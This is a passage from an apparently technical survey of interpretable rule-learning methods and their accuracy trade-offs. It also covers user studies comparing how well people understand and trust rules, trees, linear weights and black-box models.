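| f₁ | Few rules | 3 rules |
| f₂ | Few conditions | 5 conditions |
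| f₃ | Little overlap between rules for the same class | 0 (R1 and R2 share no applicant) |
| f₄ | Little overlap between rules for different classes | 1 (R1 and R3 share C) |
| f₅ | At least one rule for every class | 2 classes |
| f₆ | Precision: few wrongly covered cases | 1 (R3 wrongly covers C) |
| f₇ | Recall: many cases that some rule covers correctly | 2 (A and C) |

Five of the terms count something undesirable, so the method subtracts each count from a fixed maximum. With S as the pool of combinations, for example, f₁ is |S| minus the number of rules. The total score of a rule set R is

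score(R) = λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R),

where each weight λ is zero or more and sets how much its term matters. A bank that tolerates overlap within a class but not conflicts could choose a small λ₃ and a large λ₄. None of the terms concerns the direction of comparisons, so a high-scoring rule set can still violate a monotonicity constraint.

Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the weights automatically. They set aside 5% of the data, adjusted one weight at a time, and kept the weights that gave the most accurate predictions while keeping the rule set within limits. A rule set could have at most 15 rules, with at most 10 conditions per rule on average. The rules had to cover at least 85% of cases and include every class, and pairs of rules could overlap on at most 10% of cases on average.

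The search adds and removes candidate rules as long as the estimated score improves. Its expected score is guaranteed to be at least about two-fifths of the best possible score. The proof relies on diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that adding a rule to a small set improves the score at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. For instance, R1 adds less recall when other rules already cover most people who missed payments.

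The guarantee is less useful than it sounds, because the fixed maximums can make up nearly the whole score. With 1,000 cases, two classes, 100 combinations of up to three conditions, and weights of 1, a rule set with no rules scores 20,100,400, because it has no length, overlap or errors. Rules can add at most 1,002 points, 1,000 for recall and two for the classes, so the empty set already has more than 99.99% of the best possible score. Well-chosen weights reduce this imbalance, but evidence that the method finds good rules has to come from experiments.

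### What readability cost on medical data

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by AUC, which shows how well a model ranks patients who have a disease above those who don't. On their scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They averaged AUC over the six diseases in their medical data, then removed parts of the objective to see what each contributed.

| Version | AUC | Average overlap of a pair of rules | Mean rule length | Rules | Share of diseases with a rule |
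|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 61.19 | 0.09 | 3.17 | 12 | 100% |
| Without brevity (f₁, f₂) | 63.64 | 0.04 | 6.88 | 14 | 100% |
| Without overlap (f₃, f₄) | 61.02 | 0.16 | 3.54 | 11 | 100% |
| Without class coverage (f₅) | 59.28 | 0.01 | 3.09 | 10 | 83% |
| Without precision (f₆) | 51.26 | 0.09 | 3.19 | 12 | 100% |
| Without recall (f₇) | 53.38 | 0.10 | 3.18 | 11 | 100% |

Shortening the rules lowered AUC by about 2.5 points. The longer rules were only 13.64 points better than guessing, so this gave up about 18% of their advantage. Shortening also cut the average number of conditions per rule by more than half. Penalizing overlap did not lower AUC on this data, and overlap nearly doubled without the penalty terms.

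Brevity and low overlap also worked against each other. Without the brevity terms, the rules became longer and overlap fell from 0.09 to 0.04. Removing the class term produced two fewer rules but left none for a rare blood cancer, which a hospital might consider the worst trade-off in the table.

Random forests and boosted trees each combine many decision trees (50 in this comparison), so they are too large to read.

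| Model | AUC, bail outcomes | AUC, student performance | AUC, medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable Decision Sets | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| Bayesian Decision Lists | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |
| CN2 | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Single decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |
| Random forest | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| Boosted trees | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |

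Interpretable Decision Sets scored 1.5 to 3 points below boosted trees. But CN2, which also produces rules, had the highest AUC of any method on the medical data. It used 38 rules with almost 10 conditions each, so the lower score of Interpretable Decision Sets on that data came from keeping the rules few and short rather than from using rules. The ensembles were small by current standards, and larger ones might have widened the gap.

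### Slow searches, unstable results and low coverage

Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote that their method could learn from hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes. Filip and Kliegr could not reproduce that speed. They rewrote the software, making it up to several orders of magnitude faster, but it still couldn't handle some larger datasets. The original datasets were not public, so they tested both versions on others of similar size, and both took too long.

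They also found that repeated runs could return quite different rule sets, because the search makes random choices. An expert who approves one set might get another after retraining on the same data. The weights are also hard to set by hand, because the seven terms have different scales. A user who wants at most eight rules cannot tell which λ₁ will produce them.

*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* reports that the rules from Interpretable Decision Sets covered only 35% of test cases on average across 12 datasets, so the rest received the default prediction. The rules had covered 87% of cases in the original medical data, but Lakkaraju and colleagues had required high coverage when they chose the weights, so the 35% may partly reflect different settings. RIPPER's rules covered 31%, but low coverage matters less when the rules are meant to describe only one class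 and the default represents the other.

The same paper replaces the weights with limits that a user can understand. Its method maximizes the number of covered cases, subject to a minimum accuracy for each rule, a maximum rule length, a maximum number of rules and a maximum overlap between any two rules. A bank could state these limits in a policy document, but it would have difficulty doing so with the weights λ₁ to λ₇. The method repeatedly picks the candidate rule that covers the most cases, then discards every candidate that overlaps too much with it. The paper reports that its average coverage was more than 2.5 times that of Interpretable Decision Sets.

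### Bayesian rules and provably optimal lists

Bayesian methods express the preference for simple models as a prior, a probability that each rule set has before the program sees any data. The program then looks for the rule set R with the highest value of

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R).

The first factor rewards accuracy and the second rewards simplicity. In Bayesian Decision Lists, the prior favors lists with few rules and few conditions per rule. Wang adds a preference for reusing features, so readers have fewer to keep track of.

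At each step, Wang's search picks a misclassified case. If the rules should have covered the case, the program loosens them by adding a permitted value, removing a condition or adding a rule. If they should not have covered it, the program adds a condition or removes a rule. Wang also proves that every rule in the best model must cover a minimum number of cases. This minimum rises as the search finds better models, so the program can ignore more candidate rules.

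Such a search may still stop before reaching the best model. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the Broward County list, can prove that it has found the best one. According to Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT*, it minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + ρ × number of rules.

If ρ is 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. CORELS starts with short lists and extends them. When it can show that no extension of a list could beat the best list found so far, it discards them all without examining them.

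The proof of optimality applies only to the training data and the candidate rules in the pool, so a useful rule missing from the pool can't appear in the list. CORELS has handled hundreds of thousands of cases, but Yu and colleagues report that the datasets had at most 28 yes-or-no features and that the search considered at most 189 candidate rules.

### The smallest possible rule set

Yu and colleagues avoid the pool of candidates by expressing the whole problem in logic. They use a satisfiability solver to check whether any rule set of size N classifies every training case correctly. If none exists, they increase N by one and check again, so the first rule set they find is the smallest that does. Size is the number of conditions plus one for each rule's class, so the loan rules have size 8.

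Perfect accuracy on training data takes a long time to achieve. With 30 minutes per dataset, this method solved 350 datasets, while RIPPER solved 1,048. A version that accepts some errors to get a smaller model solved 1,024. Its rule sets had an average size of 4.18, compared with 35.14 for RIPPER, but it classified 61% of test cases correctly, compared with RIPPER's 68%, counting unsolved datasets as zero.

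On more than 400 datasets, the model was small because its rule set had no conditions and assigned every case to the same class. A rule such as "refuse everyone" is easy to understand, so size is a poor measure of readability unless the model also classifies well.

Yu and colleagues also compared the smallest sets with the smallest lists. When both had to classify the training data perfectly, lists were about half the size of sets (9.9 compared with 20.6). But explaining a single prediction took 6.9 conditions with a list and 3.3 with a set, because an explanation from a list includes the rules before the one that applies. When the models were allowed to make errors, lists gave shorter explanations, averaging 2.1 conditions compared with 3.4 for sets, because the lists were so short that there were few earlier rules to include. Rule sets may be easier to describe, as the Stanford students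 found, but they don't always give shorter explanations.

### Column generation

Column generation creates candidate rules only when the search needs them. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) describes the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Start with a few rules or none, and find the best mix of them, allowing the program to select a fraction of a rule.
2. Use that solution to calculate how much the model would gain by covering each case, and look for a new rule whose gains exceed its cost.
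3. Add the rule and repeat until no such rule exists or time runs out.
4. Choose the best combination of whole rules from those generated.

Allowing fractions makes the problem much easier to solve. No set of whole rules can do better than the best mix of fractions, so the program can also calculate how far its final rule set might be from the best possible one on the training data. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) compared the method with three alternatives in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* and found that it gave the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on 7 of 15 datasets.

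These rules all describe one class, like the refusal rules in Rudin's lending example, so they can't conflict.

### Rules that need no tie-break

A tie-break between overlapping rules can give a rule set a hidden order. In *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2022) describe a hypothetical model that diagnoses flu in a patient with a fever. If the model also has a higher-ranked rule that blood in the stool means dysentery, a full explanation must add that the patient has no blood in the stool, which the flu rule doesn't mention. Interpretable Decision Sets has the same problem because it ranks rules by F1.

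Their alternative gives each rule a probability for every class instead of a single prediction. When two rules apply, the model uses the class frequencies among all training cases that satisfy at least one of them. Yang and van Leeuwen later illustrated this with an example in which 72% of flights in winter snow and 35% of evening flights from large hubs were late. Suppose these rules cover 100 and 300 past flights, and that 20 flights satisfy both, 12 of them late. Together the rules cover 380 flights, of which 72 + 105 − 12 = 165 were late. The model therefore predicts a 43% chance of delay for an evening flight from a large hub in winter snow.

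That prediction is poor, since 60% of such flights were late. The learning method penalizes the rule set for this, so it tends to find rules that agree wherever they overlap. When two overlapping rules agree, either one is a reasonable explanation. The method also needs no weights, because it chooses the rule set that gives the shortest total description of the rules and the data, measured in bits. A new rule has to save more bits in describing the outcomes than it takes to write down.

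Some rules can still depend on others. In the 2022 version, if every case covered by one rule also satisfies a broader rule, the narrower rule takes precedence as an exception. Someone reading the broader rule still needs to know about that exception.

### Recent rule learners and black boxes

Much of the evidence so far predates the strongest current learners. In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (August 2026), Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested their method, FERL, against older and newer ones on 30 public datasets. The size column gives the average number of rules, or leaves for trees.

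| Method | Accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SamRuLe | 70.5% | 15 |
| FERL, compact | 77.8% | 6 |
| FERL, medium | 79.2% | 43 |
| NeuRules | 79.3% | 19 |
| CART (a standard decision tree) | 79.8% | 175 |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 80.6% | 28 |
| Logistic regression | 81.1% | – |
| FERL, deep | 83.2% | 143 |
| Evidential neural network | 84.7% | – |
| Gradient boosting | 85.6% | – |
| Random forest | 86.6% | – |

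The most accurate rule model was 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the random forest, but it had 143 rules. The six-rule version was almost nine points less accurate than the forest and made about two-thirds more errors. Logistic regression, which uses one weight per feature, was more accurate than every rule model with fewer than 100 rules. A hospital that wants a small readable model should therefore test other kinds of models as well as rules. The comparison omits newer neural networks pretrained on many different tables of data, which might be even more accurate.

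FERL's rules are harder to read than a reader would expect from their number, because their conditions can be partly true. If the threshold for "high debt" is 45% of income, a debt of 44% might satisfy the condition to a degree of 0.4. This makes predictions change less abruptly at thresholds, but several rules then contribute to one prediction, and the reader needs a formula to combine them.

The gap in performance between rules and black boxes depends on the problem. On the bail data, CN2 was only 0.2 AUC points behind boosted trees. That fits Rudin's argument that simple models lose least when chance strongly affects the outcome, as it does with human behavior. However, the two studies used different learners and measures.

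### Rules that a language model proposes

A language model can also write the candidate rules. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built such a system, CLIPPER, on an older rule learner called SLIPPER. It works in rounds:

1. The program draws up to 100 training cases, favoring those that the current rules handle badly.
2. The language model sees these cases with their classes and feature names, and writes one rule as a short piece of code.
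3. The program tests the rule on all the training cases. If it is good enough, the program keeps it and gives it a number of points.
4. The program reduces the weight of the cases that the rule gets right, increases the weight of those it gets wrong, and starts the next round.

Apart from a small correction, a rule's points are ½ ln(p/q), where p is the total weight of the cases it covers correctly and q is the total weight of those it covers wrongly. A rule with p = 0.30 and q = 0.05 gets about 0.9 points. The finished model adds up the points of the rules that apply and compares the total with a threshold. It runs without the language model, and a person could do the sum by hand. As in other models that add up rules, a single rule may not be a sufficient reason for the prediction.

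The table shows average test error. "Hints" means the language model also received the best single condition for each feature, which an ordinary search had found.

| Method | Error, 250 training cases (8 datasets) | Error, 1,200 training cases (7 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER with hints | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| SLIPPER | 23.1% | 22.0% |
| RuleFit | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Boosted one-condition trees | 22.4% | 21.7% |
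| FIGS | 24.4% | 22.0% |
| CORELS | 24.3% | 23.0% |

CLIPPER beat the older rule learners by small margins, but RuleFit and the boosted one-condition trees did as well as CLIPPER without using a language model. With 2,000 training cases, SLIPPER was more accurate than CLIPPER and used about 9 rules, compared with CLIPPER's 16. All the models in the table are at least partly readable, so these tests don't show how CLIPPER compares with a black-box model.

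The language model's advantage comes partly from using the meanings of the features. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features, values and classes with meaningless labels, CLIPPER's average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. These meanings might also help the model propose conditions that experts find sensible, though the study did not ask experts to judge the rules. Generating one rule at a time also helped: without hints, generating a complete rule set at once gave an error of 24.8% with 1,200 cases, compared with 22.4% for the step-by-step method.

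The gains were much larger for text, where rules have traditionally done badly. On five sets of messages and reviews, CLIPPER had an average error of 14.8% with 750 training cases, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best of the other readable models. CLIPPER's rules could match phrases and patterns, while SLIPPER's could only check whether a word was present. These patterns are exact, but a doctor who doesn't program may find them hard to read.

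*RLIE* (2025) writes rules in ordinary language instead of code and combines them with logistic regression. A language model then judges whether each rule applies to each case. A reader can understand a rule such as "the review sounds disappointed", but can't predict from its wording alone when the language model will apply it.

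## Whether people understand rules better than trees, tables and weights

A small rule set is worth some loss of accuracy only if people understand it better than the alternatives. The experimental evidence that they do is mixed, though many researchers take it for granted, as Fürnkranz and colleagues point out. Rules have done better than feature weights in some comparisons and worse in others, and decision tables have done better than both trees and rules. The word "rules" also varies in meaning between experiments. It usually refers to a decision tree, whose paths are rules that never overlap, and hardly anyone has compared weights with a printed rule set like the loan rules.

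### Decision tables, trees and written rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. An oblique rule, such as "if 10 × missed payments + debt in % ≥ 60, refuse", tests a weighted sum of several features. Participants solved problems with the models, and the researchers recorded accuracy, answer time and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better on all three, and participants also voted them the easiest to use.

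A decision table usually differs from the table of loan rules shown earlier, which had one row per rule and left overlaps in place. In a decision table, every case fits exactly one row. For the loan list R1, R2, R3, it looks like this:

| Missed payments | Debt (share of income) | Years in job | Savings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 2 | any | any | any | refuse |
| < 2 | ≥ 45% | < 2 | any | refuse |
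| < 2 | ≥ 45% | ≥ 2 | ≥ 10,000 | approve |
| < 2 | ≥ 45% | ≥ 2 | < 10,000 | refer |
| < 2 | < 45% | any | ≥ 10,000 | approve |
| < 2 | < 45% | any | < 10,000 | refer |

The six rows are the six paths of the loan tree. A decision table may therefore help readers both by lining up the features in columns and by removing conflicts. Columns probably account for some of the advantage, since they saved people a lot of time in Yuan and colleagues' layout experiment, which kept the rules the same.

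People also answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently with larger models, according to the summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014). In the experiments with alien meals, by contrast, extra lines mostly slowed people down. Questions about the logic of a model, such as whether it supports a given statement, were considerably harder than classifying a case. Huysmans and colleagues, whose participants were inexperienced students, found only limited support for the idea that each format suits a particular kind of question, so a new task doesn't necessarily need its own format.

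Other evidence favors trees, but it comes from people's opinions. The students Allahyari and Lavesson surveyed found trees easier to understand than rules. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness of Expert Systems for Decision Support* reports an experiment with the expert system DEX in which participants rated trees clearly higher than the system's other displays of logical rules, including tables.

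### Following a path or adding up weights

A linear model gives each feature a weight, multiplies it by the feature's value and adds up the results. A weighted version of the loan model could be

score = 10 × missed payments + 0.5 × debt (%) − 2 × years in job − savings (thousands) − 15,

where the bank refuses anyone with a score above zero and approves everyone else. Applicant A has no missed payments, a debt of 50% of income, one year in the job and 3,000 in savings. The score is 0 + 25 − 2 − 3 − 15 = 5, so the bank refuses. With the loan tree, a reader gets the same answer from three comparisons and no arithmetic.

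Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people can work out a model's output themselves. They recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the 930 who passed a basic addition question and said they had made a full effort. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts a weighted sum into a probability) and a very small neural network. All three were trained on data with two to five features. The data was artificial, so participants could not use outside knowledge. They worked out the model's output for one case and then answered a "what if" question about a slightly changed version of it.

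| Model | First case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Trees were significantly better than logistic regression on both questions. But the format made logistic regression harder than it had to be. Participants multiplied and added decimals, then calculated

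1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

and answered "yes" if the result was above 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is above zero, so they could have skipped the last step. The experiment shows that people follow a path more reliably than they do a long calculation. A points score with whole numbers, of the kind doctors use, might have done much better.

Even with trees, almost a quarter of answers were wrong. The researchers did not limit the depth of the trees, and accuracy fell as the path to the answer grew longer. They counted the operations a computer needs to follow a path, which came to 17 for a path with five tests and 32 for one with ten. The number of operations had no clear effect on accuracy for the other two models, perhaps because that number varied less.

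### Rules and weights that imitate a neural network

Rawshan, Wang and Lim made the most detailed comparison of the two formats in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained one neural network to sort wines by quality and another to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, each using six features. They then fitted two surrogates to each network, a decision tree called "Rules" and a linear model called "Weights". The rules were therefore paths of a tree that imitated the network, and the right answer was always the network's output.

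The 340 participants came from an online recruitment service. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check, so the results describe only about half of those who tried. Each participant worked with one dataset and saw rules, weights or a random mixture of the two. Trees were two or three tests deep, and the linear models used three or six features. Everyone did 40 forward simulation trials, with feedback on the network's prediction after each one, and then 40 counterfactual trials, for a total of more than 27,000 trials across all participants. The explanation was visible on some trials and hidden on others.

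The table shows accuracy in forward simulation, where guessing would give 50%. "Similar" means that hiding the weights made no significant difference.

| Data | Rules in view | Rules hidden | Weights in view | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | similar | 72.3% |
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | similar |

Rules beat weights by 13 points on the mushroom data when people could see the explanation. On the wine data, weights beat rules by 8 points in forward simulation when the explanation was hidden and people worked from memory, but the researchers report no significant advantage for weights when it was visible. The size of the tree or linear model made no significant difference, though the range of sizes tested was narrow.

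Rawshan and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets partly to linearity. In the wine data, a feature tends to push the prediction in the same direction by a steady amount. The mushroom data are less linear, so a feature's effect depends more on its own level or on the other features. A tree can represent this by applying different tests on different branches, while a linear model gives each feature the same weight in every case. But the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, which may have made it easier. With only two datasets, any other difference between wines and mushrooms could also be responsible.

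People with the tree in front of them still fell well short of perfect scores. Part of the reason is that the surrogates agreed with the network on only 90% of the chosen cases, so someone who followed the tree flawlessly would have scored 90%. If a person reaches the tree's own answer with probability a, whether or not the tree is right about the network, the expected score is

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a).

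The value of a is then about 86% for the score of 78.7% and about 81% for the wine score of 74.8%. The remaining answers may not all be reading errors. Participants learned after each trial what the network had predicted, and some may have deliberately given a different answer from the tree's after seeing it fail.

### Seven ways of using an explanation

Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 university students to think aloud while using both formats, to find out how people reason with each. The researchers identified seven strategies, which the table applies to the loan example.

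| Task | Explanation | Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Approximate calculation | Multiplies and adds roughly, ignoring features that contribute little |
| Predict | Weights | Feature attribution | Remembers that missed payments and debt count against the applicant, and judges by eye whether they are high |
| Predict | Tree | Traversal | Answers one test after another until reaching a leaf |
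| Change | Weights | Inverse calculation | Divides the points needed by a feature's weight |
| Change | Weights | Inverse feature attribution | Moves an influential feature until the balance seems to tip |
| Change | Tree | Threshold crossing | Moves one feature past its threshold, usually at the first or last test |
| Change | Either | Availability heuristic | Repeats a change made in an earlier case |

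These strategies suggest why people could still use the weights after they were hidden. Someone using feature attribution needs to remember little more than which way each feature counts. One student recalled that low vinegar taint, low pH and high alcohol pointed to one type of wine, and could make predictions from that. Following a tree from memory requires recalling the feature, the threshold and the branches at each step, and one mistake can lead to the wrong leaf. Another student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72.

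The researchers couldn't tell from the think-aloud sessions how often the 340 later participants used each strategy, so they built a computer model of a person who forgets, makes errors and weighs the chance of being right against the time a strategy takes. They fitted the model to each participant's answers. Its accuracy in forward simulation closely matched that of real participants across 12 conditions (a correlation of 0.91).

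According to this model, feature attribution was right 73% of the time on wine and approximate calculation 48%, which is no better than guessing. On mushrooms, approximate calculation was right 63% of the time and feature attribution 53%. The researchers think the larger numbers in the wine data made mental arithmetic harder. When simulated people saw a mixture of rules and weights, they mostly relied on the tree, even on wine, because traversal took about 9 seconds and feature attribution about 11. These times depend partly on the model's assumptions, such as one second for each item read. The figures for individual strategies are estimates, since nobody observed which strategy a participant used on a given trial.

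### Finding a change that works

In the counterfactual trials, participants had to change one feature so that the network's prediction switched. They did worse at this than at forward simulation in every format. However, the two tasks' scores aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gives 50% in forward simulation, while a random change to one feature may succeed much less often. On the wine data, participants succeeded in 43.6% of counterfactual trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. On the mushroom data, the formats did not differ significantly.

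The loan example shows why weights might help. Applicant A has a score of 5, so any change worth more than 5 points reverses the refusal. Dividing 5 by each weight shows that A could reduce debt by more than 10 percentage points, stay in the job for more than another two and a half years, or save more than another 5,000. In the loan tree, A's path ends with the test on time in the job. Crossing that threshold leads to a test on savings, which sends A to the loan officer instead of to approval. Missing two payments would cross the threshold at the top of the tree, but A would still be refused.

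But people may have read the tree correctly despite the low score for rules on wine. Success depended on the network's prediction, and the tree's thresholds only approximated the points where that prediction changed. Suppose the tree separates wines at 11% alcohol, but for a certain wine the network switches at 11.6%. A participant who raises alcohol from 10.5% to 11.1% has applied the tree correctly and still fails, which can happen only because the rules are a surrogate for the network. People with rules did make smaller changes than people with weights, probably because they remembered exact thresholds, and the simulations suggested that larger changes succeed more often.

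In the simulations, about 43% of the counterfactual trials with rules were also attributed to the availability heuristic, the least accurate strategy. Fatigue or boredom may have contributed, since these trials always came after the 40 forward ones. Slack and colleagues, who gave participants the change, found no such drop with trees. People were right 77% of the time both before and after the change. Predicting the effect of a given change is evidently much easier than thinking of a change that works.

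### Rules and weights for single predictions

Other experiments used explanations of single predictions, such as the rules that the Anchor tool produces. LIME, an older method, fits a small linear model to the black box's behavior around one case and shows the features with the largest weights. Two research groups tested both methods and reached different conclusions.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed both LIME and anchors, tested them on users in their 2018 paper on anchors. *Rules or Weights?* reports that anchors improved users' precision and reduced their effort in some forward simulation tasks. Users did not have to make a prediction for every case, and precision counts only the predictions they made. Someone who answers 10 of 20 questions and gets 9 right has a precision of 90%, while someone who answers all 20 and gets 15 right has a precision of 75%, despite predicting more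 cases correctly. This measure suits anchors because readers can see from an anchor's conditions when it applies. It is reasonable if people can refer unclear cases to someone else, but not if they must predict the model's behavior in general.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal designed the study in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid this and other problems. Their 32 participants, undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, had to answer every question. Half of the network's predictions were wrong, so participants couldn't do well by guessing the true class. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the test. They couldn't look back at the examples while answering. In the counterfactual test, the researchers altered a case and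 participants predicted the network's output for the altered version.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The income data was a table of personal details, and the text data was sentences from film reviews.

| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights) | +11.3 (p = 0.01) | +1.0 (n.s.) |
| Anchor (rules) | +5.0 (n.s.) | +1.7 (n.s.) |

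Only the improvement with LIME's weights on the income data was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal compared each method with no explanation, not with the other method, so this result doesn't show that weights were better than Anchor's rules. The 95% interval is about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about −4 to 14 for Anchor, so the true effects could well be the same. Neither format helped noticeably on film reviews.

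One example from the study shows a weakness of single rules. The network judged the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the output for an altered sentence in which "teary" replaced that word. The rule no longer applied, so it gave them no information. LIME did no better, since it gave only tiny weights to the words that had changed. A full rule set would at least have had another rule or a default for the new sentence.

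### Readable models and black boxes

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), tested whether people understand readable models better than black boxes at all. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school staff saw models that predicted whether a student would fail the final year, and the others saw models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. There were four versions:

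- a decision tree with its diagram;
- a linear regression with its formula;
- a random forest, which is a black box, with no further explanation;
- the same random forest with charts from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction.

In every version, participants learned which features influenced the model most overall. Each person used one readable model and one black box. With each, they were asked to predict the output for a given student or house and to name the feature that influenced the model most.

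On average, people did no better with the readable models than with the black boxes at predicting outputs or identifying the most important feature. They predicted outputs best with a black box, without SHAP in the school study and with SHAP in the housing study. They identified the most important feature best with linear regression and the random forest with SHAP, and worst with the tree. Many people wrongly chose the feature at the top of the tree or next to a leaf, even though they had just read which features were most important.

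Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information confuses some people. About a third of the time, participants reported being confused. In the school study, confused people were much worse at predicting the output, except when they used the black box with no explanation, where they still did well. The researchers conclude that people can understand what a model does without knowing how it works.

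Participants may have predicted the models' outputs without understanding the models. A teacher who knows that a student has failed before can predict "fail" without reading any model. The random forest was correct slightly more often than the tree (87% compared with 82% for students), so people who judged the student instead of the model would agree with the forest a little more often. Each participant made only one prediction per model, and the study used just four profiles in each field. With about 160 answers in each group, a real difference of ten points could easily fail to reach significance. The results are good evidence that a tree diagram doesn't automatically help, but weaker evidence that people understood the black box.

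### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. People can predict one case by following a single path through a tree, but to describe the whole model they have to combine the paths, and the feature at the top isn't always the most influential. A formula lists every feature once, which seems to make this easier, but raw weights can also mislead. In the loan formula, the weight is 10 for each missed payment and 0.5 for each percentage point of debt, yet raising debt from 20% to 60% of income adds as many points as two missed payments.

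Another part of the difference between the results comes from how exact the arithmetic had to be. Slack and colleagues asked people to calculate a probability, and people did clearly better with trees. Participants in *Rules or Weights?* needed only a rough idea of which way the features pushed the prediction, and weights were competitive on the wine data. A doctor using a pocket card of whole-number points falls between these conditions, but neither experiment tested that format.

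The ranking can reverse when people have to work from memory. When Rawshan and colleagues hid the explanations, people who had been shown rules scored 11 to 15 points lower, while people who had been shown weights did no measurably worse. Hase and Bansal's forward test also made people predict from memory, and some participants complained that it was hard to retain what they had learned. People working from memory may therefore do better with the direction of a few features' effects than with a tree full of exact thresholds.

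The experiments also differed in what they counted as a right answer. Slack and colleagues showed people the model itself. In *Rules or Weights?*, a person could read the surrogate tree correctly and still be marked wrong because the tree misdescribed the network. The tests by Huysmans, Slack and their colleagues are therefore a better guide than tests of surrogates to choosing a format for a model that makes the decisions itself.

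The participants were mostly students and online workers. Those in Hase and Bansal's study had technical training, while those in Huysmans and colleagues' study were inexperienced. Only Bell and colleagues chose participants by occupation, and in the housing study the match was loose, because the model was meant for government officials and tax assessors but the participants worked in renting and leasing property. Bell and colleagues' participants also made no decisions about real students or houses. None of these experiments tested doctors, judges or loan officers, the people for whom researchers most often recommend rules. The Slovenian physicians who preferred a sum of evidence to a short tree were experts in their field, but Kononenko recorded only their preference and didn't measure how accurately they could apply either explanation.

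## Whether rules help people trust a model correctly and fix it

A loan officer who can predict that the model will refuse an applicant still has to judge whether the refusal is right. People trust a model correctly when they follow its right decisions and override its wrong ones. Following wrong decisions is over-trust, and overriding right ones is under-trust.

Suppose a model that can only approve or refuse is right about 80 of 100 applications. Three officers might use it as follows:

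| Officer | Right decisions followed (of 80) | Wrong decisions overridden (of 20) | Decisions followed in total | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Overrides selectively | 76 | 12 | 84 | 88 |
| Overrides at random | 67 | 3 | 84 | 70 |

The last two officers follow the model equally often and might report trusting it equally, but one makes 18 more correct decisions than the other. The officer who follows everything would probably report the most trust. Researchers therefore can't tell from a trust rating whether the trust is warranted. They have to know which of the model's decisions were wrong and record how people responded to them.

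### Rules and examples in a diabetes task

Trust is hard to define and measure, so in *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured people's behavior instead. They asked adults without diabetes to imagine having type 1 diabetes and to decide whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. For each decision, participants were given three facts, such as the temperature and the hours of sleep, and advice from a computer system.

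One group saw a rule giving the threshold that separated the given advice from the alternative. Another saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where the alternative had been. A third saw no explanation. Each of the two experiments had 45 participants, 15 per group. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves for a fictitious system with fixed rules, so the explanations couldn't misdescribe it.

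The first experiment tested understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the fact that decided it. Participants who had seen rules named the deciding fact significantly more often than those who had seen examples or no explanations. But neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since even people without explanations named the deciding fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Participants who had seen rules rated their understanding higher than those without explanations, but these ratings did not correlate with either test score.

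In the second experiment, the system's advice was right only two-thirds of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, temperatures above 26°C called for more insulin, but the system's threshold was 31°C. Participants learned from feedback during practice that the system made mistakes. In the 30 test situations, both explanation groups followed the advice significantly more often than the group without explanations, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

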